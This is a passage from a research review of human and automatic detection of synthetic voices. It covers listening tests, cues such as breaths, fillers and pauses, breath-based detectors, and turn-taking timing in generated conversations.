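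A better check would use the same recordings in different years, and one existing comparison comes close. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* reports results for *Bot or Not?*, a public quiz that takes all its genuine and synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2019. By July 2026 the quiz had 1,681 scored responses, with a mean accuracy of 69.8%. Players in the 2021 game averaged 72.8% on the same collection, but they had the help of feedback that the quiz doesn't give until the end. Separate error rates for genuine and synthetic clips, if Lancaster published them, would show much more directly whether people now doubt genuine recordings that earlier listeners accepted.

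The stable hit rate in the game also needs explaining. Both editions played difficult systems more often, choosing among them with the weight

weight = 1 − (players' accuracy on that system so far) / (1 + ε)

where ε is a small constant, 0.03 in 2021. A system that players caught 99% of the time had a weight of 0.04, and one that they caught 55% of the time had a weight of 0.47, so the harder system came up 12 times as often. This makes good use of players' time, but it means that the pooled hit rate describes the game's own mix of fakes. It is not an average over all the systems, nor over the fakes that people meet in daily life.

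In 2026, that mix included many older designs. Players caught 75.4% of clips from traditional systems such as Tacotron 2, but only 65.9% from systems that predict codec tokens and 61.3% from commercial services. Combined with the false alarm rate of 35.9%, the rate for commercial services gives a d-prime of about 0.65. Flow-matching systems are also recent, but players caught 76.8% of their clips, so newer designs aren't always harder to detect.

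Müller works for the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. The game included Resemble's products, and the finding that commercial voices are the most convincing could help its sales. The paper states the affiliation, and the authors have released every answer, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Why headline accuracies differ

The table shows the same two error rates for each test. The d-primes for Lavan and colleagues are averages of individual listeners' values, and the others are calculated from average or pooled rates.

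| Test | Listeners | Synthetic clips | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 472 | 13 systems from ASVspoof 2019 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems, old and new | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 50 | ElevenLabs voices | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
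| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |

The generator explains much of the variation. A study's date is a poor guide to which generator it tested, because researchers often reuse old collections. Lancaster's 2026 result of 69.8% comes from fakes that were at least seven years old, so it is weak evidence of how well people would detect a current synthetic voice. Even fakes from one company can differ a great deal, as the two ElevenLabs rows from Lavan and colleagues show.

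The choice of genuine clips matters just as much, because a false alarm is a genuine clip that a listener judges synthetic. Listeners may be suspicious of clean studio speech without breaths or of a poor recording.

The share of fakes also affects overall accuracy. Listeners who heard Lavan and colleagues' clones averaged 52% on an even mix of real and fake clips. With the same error rates on each type, they would have scored 60% if one clip in ten were fake and 44% if nine in ten were. Listeners would probably also answer differently as they noticed the proportion of fakes.

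Listeners in all the tests in the table were told that some voices were artificial. Those in the disguised WhatsApp test by Malinka and colleagues were not, and Sun and colleagues cite that test as evidence that prior information affects whether people recognise a fake. Barrington and colleagues expect less attentive listeners in real situations to be easier to fool. The accuracies in the table therefore probably overstate how well a distracted person would do on an unexpected fake call. However, none of these listeners could question the voice, as people can in a spoken Turing test or on a real call.

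### Practice and training

Practice with immediate feedback improves accuracy at first, but the gains soon level off. Among people who played at least 20 rounds of the 2021 game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80%, then stopped rising. In the 2026 edition, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. Some of the second gain may be because better players were more likely to continue, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50. Players may also have learned to recognize particular generators, which would help less against a new one.

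Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested training that gave listeners no feedback on their answers. Thirty native Mandarin speakers aged 20 to 32 judged 297 sentences, listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new recordings. The synthetic voices were clones of three speakers, made with the open-source system GPT-SoVITS. The researchers made one version from short samples alone and a closer imitation by training the system further on a recorded story.

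After training, average d-prime rose from 0.51 to 0.76 for the weaker clones, which would correspond to an increase from about 60% to 65% correct in a balanced test with no response bias. For the closer imitations, it rose from 0.27 to 0.34, or from about 55% to 57% correct. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall effect of training narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057), so a small benefit remains quite possible, but 30 people were too few to confirm it or rule it out.

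Response bias changed more clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners answered "AI" more often because they had noticed that two thirds of the recordings were synthetic. The direction of the change is hard to confirm because the published figures contradict each other. Listeners appear to become more reluctant to answer "human" when human speech is treated as the signal, but more reluctant to answer "AI" when AI speech is, even though these were the only two possible answers. Training that only made people answer "fake" more often would also make them label more real speech as fake.

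The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Before training, the brain's response to the rhythm of the speech did not differ reliably between human voices and clones. Afterwards it differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Listeners' brains may have begun to register differences that didn't yet influence their answers. The researchers didn't test whether longer training would help listeners use those differences. They also had no comparison group that heard unlabelled stories, so some of the change could have come from listening to the voices for another 12 minutes.

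More targeted training may work better. Bhalli and colleagues (2024), as described by Sun and colleagues, taught undergraduates to listen for particular features of speech. Afterwards, the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and did better on clips that had puzzled them, but Sun and colleagues call the gains from such training modest.

### Age, language and familiar voices

In 2021, older players did worse, which might reflect hearing loss or less experience with synthetic media. In 2026, age made no meaningful difference, but the analysis covered only people aged 18 to 49, so pensioners may still do worse. Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners were 18 to 77, also found no significant effect of age. Self-rated computer skill didn't matter in 2021, but in 2026 people who gave themselves the top rating scored about four points higher than everyone else.

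Results are mixed on whether listeners do better in their native language. Native English speakers had a slight advantage in the 2021 game and no significant one in 2026. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 native listeners with Spanish and Japanese clips and found 59% accuracy overall. Listeners did better in their own language.

A familiar accent can make people more likely to believe a voice is human without making them better at telling human voices from synthetic ones. Lavan and colleagues found that UK listeners rated British-accented voices as more real than American-accented ones and more often judged them to be human. This preference did not differ systematically between human and synthetic voices. A fraudster might therefore gain some credibility by choosing a local accent, regardless of how well the software worked.

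Knowing the speaker personally could make a cloned voice easier or harder to detect. A daughter has heard her mother tell jokes, lose her temper and answer the phone, so she might notice when a clone gets these wrong. But hearing what sounds like her mother may also stop her from listening for flaws. Tests with unfamiliar speakers, such as those of Barrington and Lavan, can't show which effect is stronger.

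Famous voices offer a partial test of how familiarity affects listeners' judgments. University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced a study in August that will play people genuine recordings of the actor and a licensed ElevenLabs replica. The release reports no results. The study will need a comparison with an unfamiliar voice to isolate the effect of familiarity. Most people also know Caine's voice from scripted film performances, not from conversation.

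### Poor lines and misplaced confidence

Telephone sound might hide the flaws in a synthetic voice, or it might make a real voice seem artificial. Lancaster designed its quiz to measure such effects. Its 201 synthetic clips cover three levels of voice quality and three of line quality, from telephone to studio, with 22 or 23 clips in each combination. Comparing poor and excellent voices at each level of line quality could show whether a bad line makes the best fakes harder to detect or mainly the crude ones. The results published so far give only overall scores.

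Listeners often cite background noise as a clue. Those in Barrington and colleagues' two experiments mentioned it 79 times when asked how they decided, but the clips' average noise level had no significant effect on performance. The researchers advise people to ignore background noise and concentrate on the caller's voice. That seems sensible, since a fraudster can add traffic noise to a cloned voice, and a real relative may also call from a busy street.

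People's confidence in their judgements is another weak guide. Erscoi and Kinnunen found systematic overconfidence among 47 native English speakers in the United States. The listeners' average confidence was 71.5%, while their combined verdicts were right for 12 of 20 clips (60%). Lancaster also asks participants to rate their confidence before and after the quiz, but has not yet reported how the ratings relate to scores.

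A single quiz score is also poor evidence of ability. In Lancaster's quiz, scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 clips out of 15. If every participant had a 69.8% chance of judging each clip correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.8. Luck therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in scores, and an employer who used one short quiz to pick staff with a good ear would be selecting mostly on luck.

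### Labels and other reasons to trust a clip

Listeners normally have some indication of where a voice came from, such as a caller's number or the name of a news site. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied three kinds of context. They told some participants that the audio came from a promising new technology and others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform. They showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips. On a random half of trials, they labeled the clip as coming from a verified source, whether or not it was genuine.

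None of the three factors had a statistically significant main effect on how well people marked the synthetic stretches or how they rated the voices. The label did seem to influence how people worked, as participants spent about half a minute less on labelled clips and more often added a mark and then deleted it.

These results don't rule out an effect of labels. Participants marked 3.1 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent, but with a standard error of 2.2 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one point less to seven points more. Seven points would be a large effect, since participants marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall. The study was less able to detect effects of the instructions and pictures, because each participant saw only one version of them. Participants also knew that their task was to find fakes, which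 probably made a reassuring label less persuasive than it would be in a news feed.

Participants in this study marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the genuine speech as suspicious, and d-prime for the scoring windows was 0.43. The 8.3% can't be compared directly with the much higher accuracies in other tests, because participants were marking suspicious moments and the scoring divided each clip into windows of 0.2 seconds. Someone who became certain that a ten-second clip was fake and placed one flag would get credit for roughly 4% of it. When the researchers combined everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classified as partly synthetic, so the group had noticed something in each.

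### People and detectors on the same clips

People and software can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. Warren and colleagues (2024) compared the two on several data sets, and their listeners averaged 73% accuracy, according to Barrington and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that these listeners recognised genuine speech more often than several standard detectors did, and caught some poor or robotic fakes that the software missed. The listeners relied on language and intuition, but Müller and Choong note that preconceptions about accents and noise misled them.

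Müller and colleagues found more overlap between people and detectors in 2021. One of their detectors reached 95% accuracy by exploiting a flaw in the data, where silence tended to indicate that a clip was genuine. After they removed the silence at the start and end of each clip, a detector had much the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Both were right only 50% to 60% of the time on two advanced text-to-speech systems, and more than 95% of the time on three others. One system's speech was hard for the detector but not for people, possibly because the system's developers had trained it against another network that looked for traces a machine could detect.

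The two findings can both be true, because Müller and colleagues compared average accuracy for each generator, and two judges can each catch 60% of a generator's clips while missing different ones. Warren and colleagues also used different detectors than Müller and colleagues, and more data sets.

In the 2026 game, the detector was right 94.5% of the time, more than 25 percentage points better than the players. Its training data included public and internal collections, and the game's fakes came largely from public collections, so it may have trained on output from the same generators. This makes its result weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes from an unseen generator. Müller and Choong describe its accuracy as stable since 2021, but their 2021 figure of 95.5% appears to come from the detector that exploited silence.

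Players found commercial voices hardest to detect, followed by the systems that predict codec tokens. The detector did worst on the codec-token systems, where it missed 16.3% of clips, and on systems that start from noise and gradually remove it, where it missed 15.3%. Players missed 34.1% of the codec-token clips. If the players' and detector's errors were independent, both would miss about 5.6% of these clips. If every clip that fooled the detector also fooled players, both would miss 16.3%. The public data include both answers for every round, so researchers can measure the overlap.

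Catching a clip when either judge objects would also add the false alarms of both, and players flagged more than a third of genuine clips. A better method weighs the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the detector's misses and false alarms were equally frequent, which would give it a d-prime of about 3.2, compared with 0.92 for the players. If their evidence were independent and someone combined it perfectly, d-prime would be

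√(3.2² + 0.92²) ≈ 3.3

and accuracy would rise only from 94.5% to about 95%. Human listening adds little where a detector works that well, but it could add more where the detector struggles.

Groh and colleagues (2021) studied how seeing a detector's prediction affects people's judgments of deepfake videos, in experiments involving 15,016 people. According to Müller and colleagues, people who saw the prediction did better overall, but their accuracy fell when the prediction was wrong. The audio game didn't test whether the same happens with voices, because players saw the detector's answer only after giving their own.

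## Hesitations, fillers and breaths as clues

Listeners who judge a voice to be human often say they heard an "um", a breath or a stumble. Such a sound can make people more likely to answer "real", but it distinguishes real from synthetic speech only if it occurs more often, or in a different form, in one than in the other. If half of all real clips and half of all synthetic clips contain an "um", a listener who trusts it will accept more clips of both kinds, which changes response bias without improving d-prime. A sound can also distinguish the two without persuading listeners, since software can measure small differences in breath length that listeners never mention.

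### Why people hesitate and breathe

Most people choose their words as they speak. If the next word isn't ready, they may say "um", stretch a sound or repeat a phrase ("we could, we could walk"). They may also abandon a sentence and start another, or correct a word they have just said ("on Tuesday, sorry, Thursday"). Text-to-speech software usually has the whole sentence before it produces any sound, so any hesitations come from its script or imitate its training recordings.

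People speak while exhaling and have to stop to inhale, usually between phrases, so where they breathe also reflects how they planned the sentence. Laughter, tongue clicks, swallowing and the pop of air against a microphone come from the body too. A generator can produce speech without breaths or any of these other sounds, although it can reproduce them.

*DRIVE* (Chavda, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) cites a 2001 count in which 5.9% of the words in Switchboard, a collection of real telephone calls, were disfluent, or about nine a minute at 150 words a minute. Estimates vary with what annotators count, particularly whether they include fillers and silent pauses. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (Layton, de Andrade et al., 2024) cites a range of 8 to 14 breaths a minute in both read and spontaneous speech.

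A ten-second clip would therefore have about 25 words, one or two of them disfluent, and one or two breaths. Disfluent words often occur together in a single stumble, and some people rarely stumble, so many genuine clips this short contain no disfluency. The absence of disfluency in a short clip is weak evidence that the clip is synthetic.

Fillers and false starts can strongly suggest a human speaker, even in writing. Chavda and colleagues had a language model write conversations between a driver and a car's voice assistant, with fillers, false starts and corrections in the driver's lines. Two evaluators compared 140 of these with more fluent conversations collected from people. On average, they chose the machine-written conversation as the more human-like one 123 times. Using their choices to identify the human conversations would have given the wrong answer almost nine times in ten, though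 two evaluators are very few and they weren't trying to identify the machine's work.

### Spontaneous speech in Spanish and Japanese

If software struggles to imitate hesitations, cloned interviews should be easier to catch than cloned audiobooks. San Segundo and colleagues tested this with 80 clips, half from audiobooks and half from celebrity interviews, divided equally between Spanish and Japanese. For each genuine clip, they used ElevenLabs to make a clone that spoke the same words. They made at least three versions of each clone and kept the one they judged best. The listeners were 28 native Spanish speakers and 26 native Japanese speakers.

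Overall accuracy was 59%, but both groups were better at recognising genuine clips than clones. The averages for each type of clip are more informative because they can be used to calculate d-prime and response bias. The table covers clips in the listeners' own language, and a positive bias means that listeners tended to answer "real".

| Listeners | Clips | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d-prime | Response bias |
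|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | audiobooks | 51% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | interviews | 71% | 23% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | audiobooks | 65% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | interviews | 49% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Spanish listeners told real from cloned speech much better in interviews than in audiobooks. The Japanese listeners called both genuine and cloned speech real more often in interviews than in audiobooks, and their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d-prime, hardly changed.

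San Segundo and colleagues suggest that the Japanese interview clones may have been better than expected. Also, 39% of the Spanish group reported training in linguistics, compared with none of the Japanese group. When listeners judged a foreign language, d-prime ranged from about zero to 0.4. The researchers' explanation, that people need to know a language well to interpret its hesitations, is plausible, but listeners to a foreign language also miss wrong accents and odd stress.

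The Spanish result is hard to attribute to disfluency alone. Listeners always heard the interviews in the second half of the test, after 40 audiobook clips, and had to explain each answer only in that half, which may have made them listen more carefully. The interview voices also belonged to celebrities, though listeners who said they knew a voice did no better. Each combination of language and style had ten genuine speakers, so a few unusually good or bad clones could change the averages.

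Listeners explained which clues persuaded them, and the researchers reduced each explanation to key words. On the Spanish listeners' list, intonation appeared 130 times, pauses 66, hesitation 34 and breathing 33. On the Japanese list, inflection appeared 61 times, breathing 36, pauses 30 and hesitation 21. Laughter appeared 15 times on each list, even though only a few genuine clips contained any. Fillers appeared only 12 times in total.

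San Segundo and colleagues conclude that detectors could benefit from using disfluencies and non-speech sounds because these appear to be robust indicators of naturalness in both languages. The word counts don't establish that, since listeners who judge wrongly may cite the same clues as those who judge correctly. In a 2023 test by Mai and colleagues, listeners mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether they had judged a clip correctly or not. To find out whether breathing distinguishes genuine clips from cloned ones, researchers would have to compare how often it occurs in each, or measure how often listeners were right when they relied on it.

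### The same "um" from a person and a machine

Bhatti and colleagues gave human and synthetic speakers the same fillers. They wrote four openings for scam calls, from a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a television game show, and included "uh", "um" and repeated words in the text. Two American men and two stock voices from the speech service Play.ht read the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which produced eight human and eight synthetic clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The presence of a filler therefore couldn't show whether a speaker was human, though its pronunciation still could.

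The 22 listeners, all in the United States, correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time. The researchers coded 315 reasons for these judgments, and 112 of them were interruptions or other signs of imperfection, including 28 mentions of fillers, 22 of hesitations and 14 of breathing sounds. When the voices read a bank script calmly, 16 of the 22 listeners thought the synthetic voice was human, and 11 thought the man reading the same words was AI.

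Bhatti and colleagues describe the listeners as "reliably worse than random guessing" but also report a d-prime of about zero, which is hard to reconcile with that description. If listeners had answered only "human" or "AI" and made errors equally often on both kinds of clip, 37.5% accuracy would mean a d-prime of −0.64. They would have heard a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

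The "unsure" answers, which counted as errors, explain much of the discrepancy. The paper gives the most common answer for each clip and the share of listeners who chose it. Together with the total of 132 correct answers out of 352, these shares imply that listeners answered "unsure" about 12% to 20% of the time and that 42% to 47% of their other answers were right. The same figures put d-prime for the pooled answers between about −0.6 and 0.1, a range that includes zero but is mostly negative.

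The paper's statistical test compares 37.5% with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but doesn't account for "unsure" answers. It also treats the 352 answers as independent, although they came from 22 people listening to the same 16 clips. The data support the conclusion that these listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, but don't establish that the synthetic voices systematically misled them.

The human side of the comparison is even weaker. Both men were reading from scripts, so they said "uh" because it was written there, not because they were searching for the next word. One script had "Uh." as a separate sentence, which would be hard for anyone to read naturally. Some listeners may therefore have correctly noticed that the men were not speaking spontaneously and mistaken them for machines.

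The experiment also had no version of the scripts without fillers, so it cannot measure how much the fillers contributed to the synthetic voices' success. A larger study could record unscripted conversations, transcribe them exactly, and synthesise each one with and without its disfluencies. A scammer can add an "um" to a synthetic voice by typing it, and people say they find such details convincing.

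### Detectors that measure breaths and pauses

Software can count breaths and pauses more consistently than a listener can, and in 2024 this seemed enough to detect synthetic speech. Layton and colleagues trained a program to find breaths using about five hours of podcasts by four speakers. They then measured breaths per minute, average breath length and average time between breaths in each of 333 audio versions of news articles. A simple classifier using these three measurements correctly identified all 205 synthetic and all 27 human recordings in its test set.

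The perfect score came from a narrow test. The recordings came from four news outlets, two with synthetic voices and two with human readers. No outlet appeared in both the training and the test data, so the test compared one outlet's synthetic audio with another's human narration. The method made no errors on the 27 human recordings, but with so few, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. Layton and colleagues expected their method to do worse once synthetic speech included frequent breaths.

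Kulangareth, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns*, measured only the timing of speech and silence, not the sound of breaths. In 2023 they recorded 49 people in Toronto reading paragraphs aloud, then cloned their voices with ElevenLabs, Podcastle and Descript. In the training data, real readers made 11.7 short pauses (0.1 to 0.5 seconds) and 7.0 longer ones per minute, while the clones made 9.5 and 5.8.

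Those differences are small compared with the variation among recordings. If the pause rates follow normal curves, someone who counted only the short pauses would have a d-prime of about 0.5 and be right about 60% of the time. The detector combined five measures of timing and reached 79% accuracy and an AUC of 0.88. It caught 87% of clips from Descript, which was not in its training data, and 76% of clips from the two generators it had trained on. That is encouraging, but all three services dated from the same summer. Since everyone was reading, the data also provide little evidence about the pauses people make while thinking of what to say.

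A newer and much larger test had weaker results. Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, calculated 36 measures of breathing, voice quality and timing for about 12,000 genuine and 70,000 synthetic English recordings from public collections. Each recording lasted at least 14 seconds, because shorter ones contain too few breaths and pauses to measure. The better of two classifiers had an equal error rate of 21.4% when the training and test recordings came from the same collections. When the researchers tested on a pair of collections excluded from training, the lowest equal error rate was 32.8%. That corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.9, similar to that of the players in the 2026 listening game, although they heard different clips.

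Even the 21.4% error rate may partly reflect differences between collections. Two of them contained only synthetic speech, so a classifier could do better by recognising the collection. After the researchers removed these two from training, the same classifier's error rate on the remaining collections was 41.3%, not far from chance. Staněk and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether the differences they found come from human physiology or from the data sets.

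The simpler of their classifiers assigns a weight to each measure. Longer breaths and faster articulation counted towards "synthetic", while more frequent breaths and longer pauses counted towards "genuine". The rate of fillers was not among the ten most influential measures. Fillers may still be a clue in conversation, since public collections contain a lot of read speech, in which people have little reason to say "um". The weights are also not a guide to what to listen for. Two closely related measures of shimmer, the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, had large weights in opposite directions, so neither weight means much by itself.

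Breaths may be more useful as an addition to a detector that already works well. *BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a large neural network trained on speech and adds a module that emphasises moments when a breath is audible. On the In-the-Wild collection of celebrity recordings, the equal error rate was 4.70% with the module and 6.16% without it. Other components mattered about as much. For example, removing the one that analyses sound frequencies raised the error rate to 6.01%.

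The breath module did not help on a test set that imitates telephone and internet calls, where the error rate was 1.15% with the module and 1.06% without it. The detector processed only about four seconds of each recording, and at 8 to 14 breaths a minute, many stretches of that length would contain no breath. Some of the improvement on In-the-Wild may therefore come from the way the module changes training rather than from the breaths it finds.

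To test whether these methods still work when the imitation improves, researchers could use one generator to produce the same speech with and without realistic breaths and pauses, then compare the detection rates. Without such a test, the drop from Layton's perfect score to error rates of 21% to 33% is at most suggestive, because the recordings differ in many other ways.

### Which clues still separate real from synthetic

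In the 2025 and 2026 evidence, how a speaker times and pronounces words is a more dependable clue than whether an "um", a laugh or a breath occurs. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) notes that many of the known differences in speaking rate, pauses and the length of individual sounds have shrunk as synthesis has improved, but remain useful to detectors. Software can average such small differences over a long recording, which a listener can hardly do by ear.

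A clone's accent is a more promising clue for someone who knows the speaker. Sun and colleagues explain that generators trained to minimise their average error drift towards the typical speaker and lose individual habits. San Segundo's listeners cited regional accent six times and were right each time. In one case, the real celebrity spoke Andalusian Spanish and the clone spoke Castilian. When listeners mentioned a particular consonant, they were right 11 times out of 13. For example, one noticed that a clone pronounced the "s" sounds that the celebrity usually weakens.

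These numbers are small, and all 13 remarks about consonants came from five people. Spanish listeners were right about 66% of the time on interviews overall, and at that rate they would get at least 11 out of 13 right by luck about one time in eight. Listeners were also right all five times they mentioned background noise, but background noise is much easier to fake.

In Bhalli's 2024 training study, undergraduates learned to listen for pitch, pauses, audible breaths, sound quality and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t", but they improved only modestly. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) reports that a control group who only read a passage about audio deepfakes also became slightly more accurate. Some of the benefit of such training may therefore come from knowing more about fakes in general.

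Experienced professionals also miss many synthetic sentences. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (November 2026), forensic voice examiners judged sentences in English and in Czech, the language of their casework. They caught 94% of the fully synthetic English sentences from YourTTS, an older open-source system, but 65% of those from ElevenLabs. In Czech, the figures were 84% and 63%. Individual examiners made opposite errors. One accepted every genuine sentence and missed most of the ElevenLabs fakes, while another caught all of those fakes but called most of the genuine sentences synthetic.

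## Turn-taking and judgements of whole conversations

Two people in conversation decide from moment to moment who speaks next, how soon to reply and when to murmur agreement. A synthetic conversation can therefore sound wrong in its timing or wording even when both voices are convincing. In a 2025 listening test, people recognised voice assistants in short recorded conversations about 84% of the time, even though the researchers had removed most differences in timing. They recognised scripted conversations in which text-to-speech software voiced both sides only 64% of the time.

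### How people time their turns

In the standard account (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), people apply three rules wherever a turn could end. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question, that person should start. Otherwise, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

People apply these rules quickly. The typical gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, but speakers need at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, as Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. A listener who waited for silence would need about 550 milliseconds to respond, 200 to notice that speech had stopped and 350 to choose between two prepared answers, yet 70% to 82% of turn changes happen within 500. Listeners must therefore predict how a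 turn will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. In one experiment, brain activity showed signs of this preparation about 1.2 seconds before the end of predictable turns.

Replies are normally so quick that listeners read meaning into a delay. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before a refusal or some other unwelcome answer. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers his own question with "Probably not." A machine that always takes a second to reply may therefore sound reluctant rather than artificial.

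*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the mean gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. English was near the middle at 236. Answers to questions seem to be a fair sample of conversational timing, since a Dutch comparison cited in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* found no significant difference in timing between answers and other turn changes.

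Other studies have found a wider range. *Human turn-taking development* cites a mean of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, while *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds before answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language. Software that flagged every slow reply as synthetic would therefore mislabel real speech more often in some languages than in others.

People also start speaking before the other person has finished. In 348 Switchboard telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found overlap at 30% of turn changes, with a median length of about a fifth of a second. Of the 200 overlaps they examined in detail, 73% involved a backchannel or a short word of agreement, such as "yeah".

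*TurnBench* (2026) measured how long speakers in real recorded conversations, including arguments, kept talking after someone interrupted and took the turn. The median was 1.48 seconds. Interrupted speakers in the Tencent conversations fade out much sooner, so they may give way too readily.

Conversation also needs repair, which means resolving problems in hearing or understanding, such as by asking "Who?" before answering. Two generated speakers who share a script never mishear each other, so their conversation contains repair only if the script includes it.

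### Timing in generated conversations

Measurements of overlap vary even within the same corpus, partly because methods differ in how they separate speech from silence and one turn from the next. Levinson and Torreira found two people speaking at once for 3.8% of the time in Switchboard calls, while Pan and colleagues found 6.7%. The 4.2% that Pan and colleagues measured for their joined clips falls between these two human figures. *TurnBench* finds overlap at 43% of Switchboard's turn changes, compared with Levinson and Torreira's 30%. An overlap figure from a suspicious recording therefore means little unless the same software has also measured genuine recordings.

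The spread of the gaps between turns may be more useful than their average. *Agentic-DuplexGen* (2026) compared 5,611 turn changes in clinical conversations with those in dialogues made by joining clips. The gaps in the joined dialogues formed a single peak near zero, while the real conversations had many overlaps and a long tail of silences. The paper also presents a generator that reproduces both features, so this difference will help detect only dialogues made by simpler methods.

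NotebookLM's podcasts are similarly regular. Arnold, Ballier and Saloev (2026), in *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing*, used software to measure about 6,000 turn changes in 51 episodes from July to November 2025. The median gap was 287 milliseconds when the lower-pitched host followed the higher-pitched one, and 310 the other way round. The means were only slightly higher, at 319 and 337, so long silences must have been rare. In 30 American sitcoms, the medians were 505 and 550 milliseconds, and the means were above 1,200.

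Arnold and colleagues conclude that NotebookLM compresses human timing towards a minimum, but they compare it with sitcoms, which are a poor guide to ordinary talk because actors wait for laughter and editors put cuts between lines. The median gap in the sitcoms was 711 milliseconds close to a cut and 424 elsewhere. Levinson and Torreira cite a study of American telephone calls between friends in which the median gap was 264 to 347 milliseconds, depending on how the researchers detected speech. NotebookLM's typical gap is within that range.

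Arnold and colleagues also state that NotebookLM produces no overlapping turns, whereas Rettberg heard constant overlap between its hosts. Their observations may differ because software that divides a recording into turns can miss a short word spoken while the other host is talking, or because the product changed during the collection period. Having human annotators count the overlaps would settle the question.

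A synthetic conversation can have a realistic amount of overlap and still be unconvincing. J-Moshi, a Japanese version of the live system Moshi, overlaps more than the English original, just as Japanese speakers overlap more than English speakers. In *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), listeners rated its dialogues 2.7 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for real ones. Re-synthesised real dialogues scored 3.9, so audio processing accounts for perhaps a third of the difference. Re-synthesis also lowered ratings for meaningfulness from 4.5 to 3.9, although the words presumably stayed the same. Listeners evidently find it hard to judge what speakers say separately from how they sound.

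### Wording without the sound

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compared transcripts of 200 Switchboard conversations with six sets of about 200 conversations written by language models. The prompts matched the real calls in topic and in the speakers' age, sex and education.

Turns in the main part of the real calls averaged 14 words. GPT-4's averaged 53 to 56 words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78 to 84. At 150 words a minute, an average Claude turn would last more than half a minute. Two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, averaged 17 and 19 words. They wrote each conversation all at once, while the larger models wrote one turn at a time, so turn length may depend as much on the method as on the model.

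The speakers generated by the larger models also agreed with each other too much. Mayor and colleagues scored how similar each turn was in meaning to the one before it. The score was 0.57 early in the real calls and 0.55 later, but rose from 0.80 to 0.83 in one set of GPT-4 conversations. In that set, 24% of turns began with "absolutely".

The models found small words such as "uh-huh" harder to imitate than topics. "Uh-huh" occurred about once per 100 words in the real calls. GPT-4 and Claude used it about once per 700 to 800 words when the prompt asked for it, and hardly ever otherwise. They also tended to follow it with a full turn, whereas people often say it and let the other person continue. With the same instruction, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh". Most models included "how are you" in nearly every opening, but it appeared in fewer than 30% of real openings. In some generated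 conversations, strangers ended by arranging to meet.

Readers noticed these differences only in longer excerpts. Mayor and colleagues showed 741 people four-turn snippets, and readers judged 44% of the real ones and 38% of the generated ones to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another 340 people read excerpts of at least 400 words, with a £1 bonus for a correct answer. They judged the real excerpts human 64% of the time and the generated ones 29%. These rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.15 for snippets and 0.9 for long excerpts.

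The long-excerpt result rests on only five real conversations, and one set of Claude excerpts was judged human 48% of the time. Real talk can also look odd when written down, and only 14 of 49 judgements of real openings were "human".

Newer models may write better dialogue, and a careful prompt can correct some of these habits. Turn length is also a less stable clue than it appears from the English figures. In *TurnTurk-GPT*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's turns in Turkish dialogues were too short, averaging 8.7 words compared with 26.9 in six real video calls. Part of the difference arises because they did not let a backchannel split a real speaker's turn. The generated turns were complete sentences without self-corrections or pauses in the middle, which may be a better clue than their length.

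### A spoken Turing test

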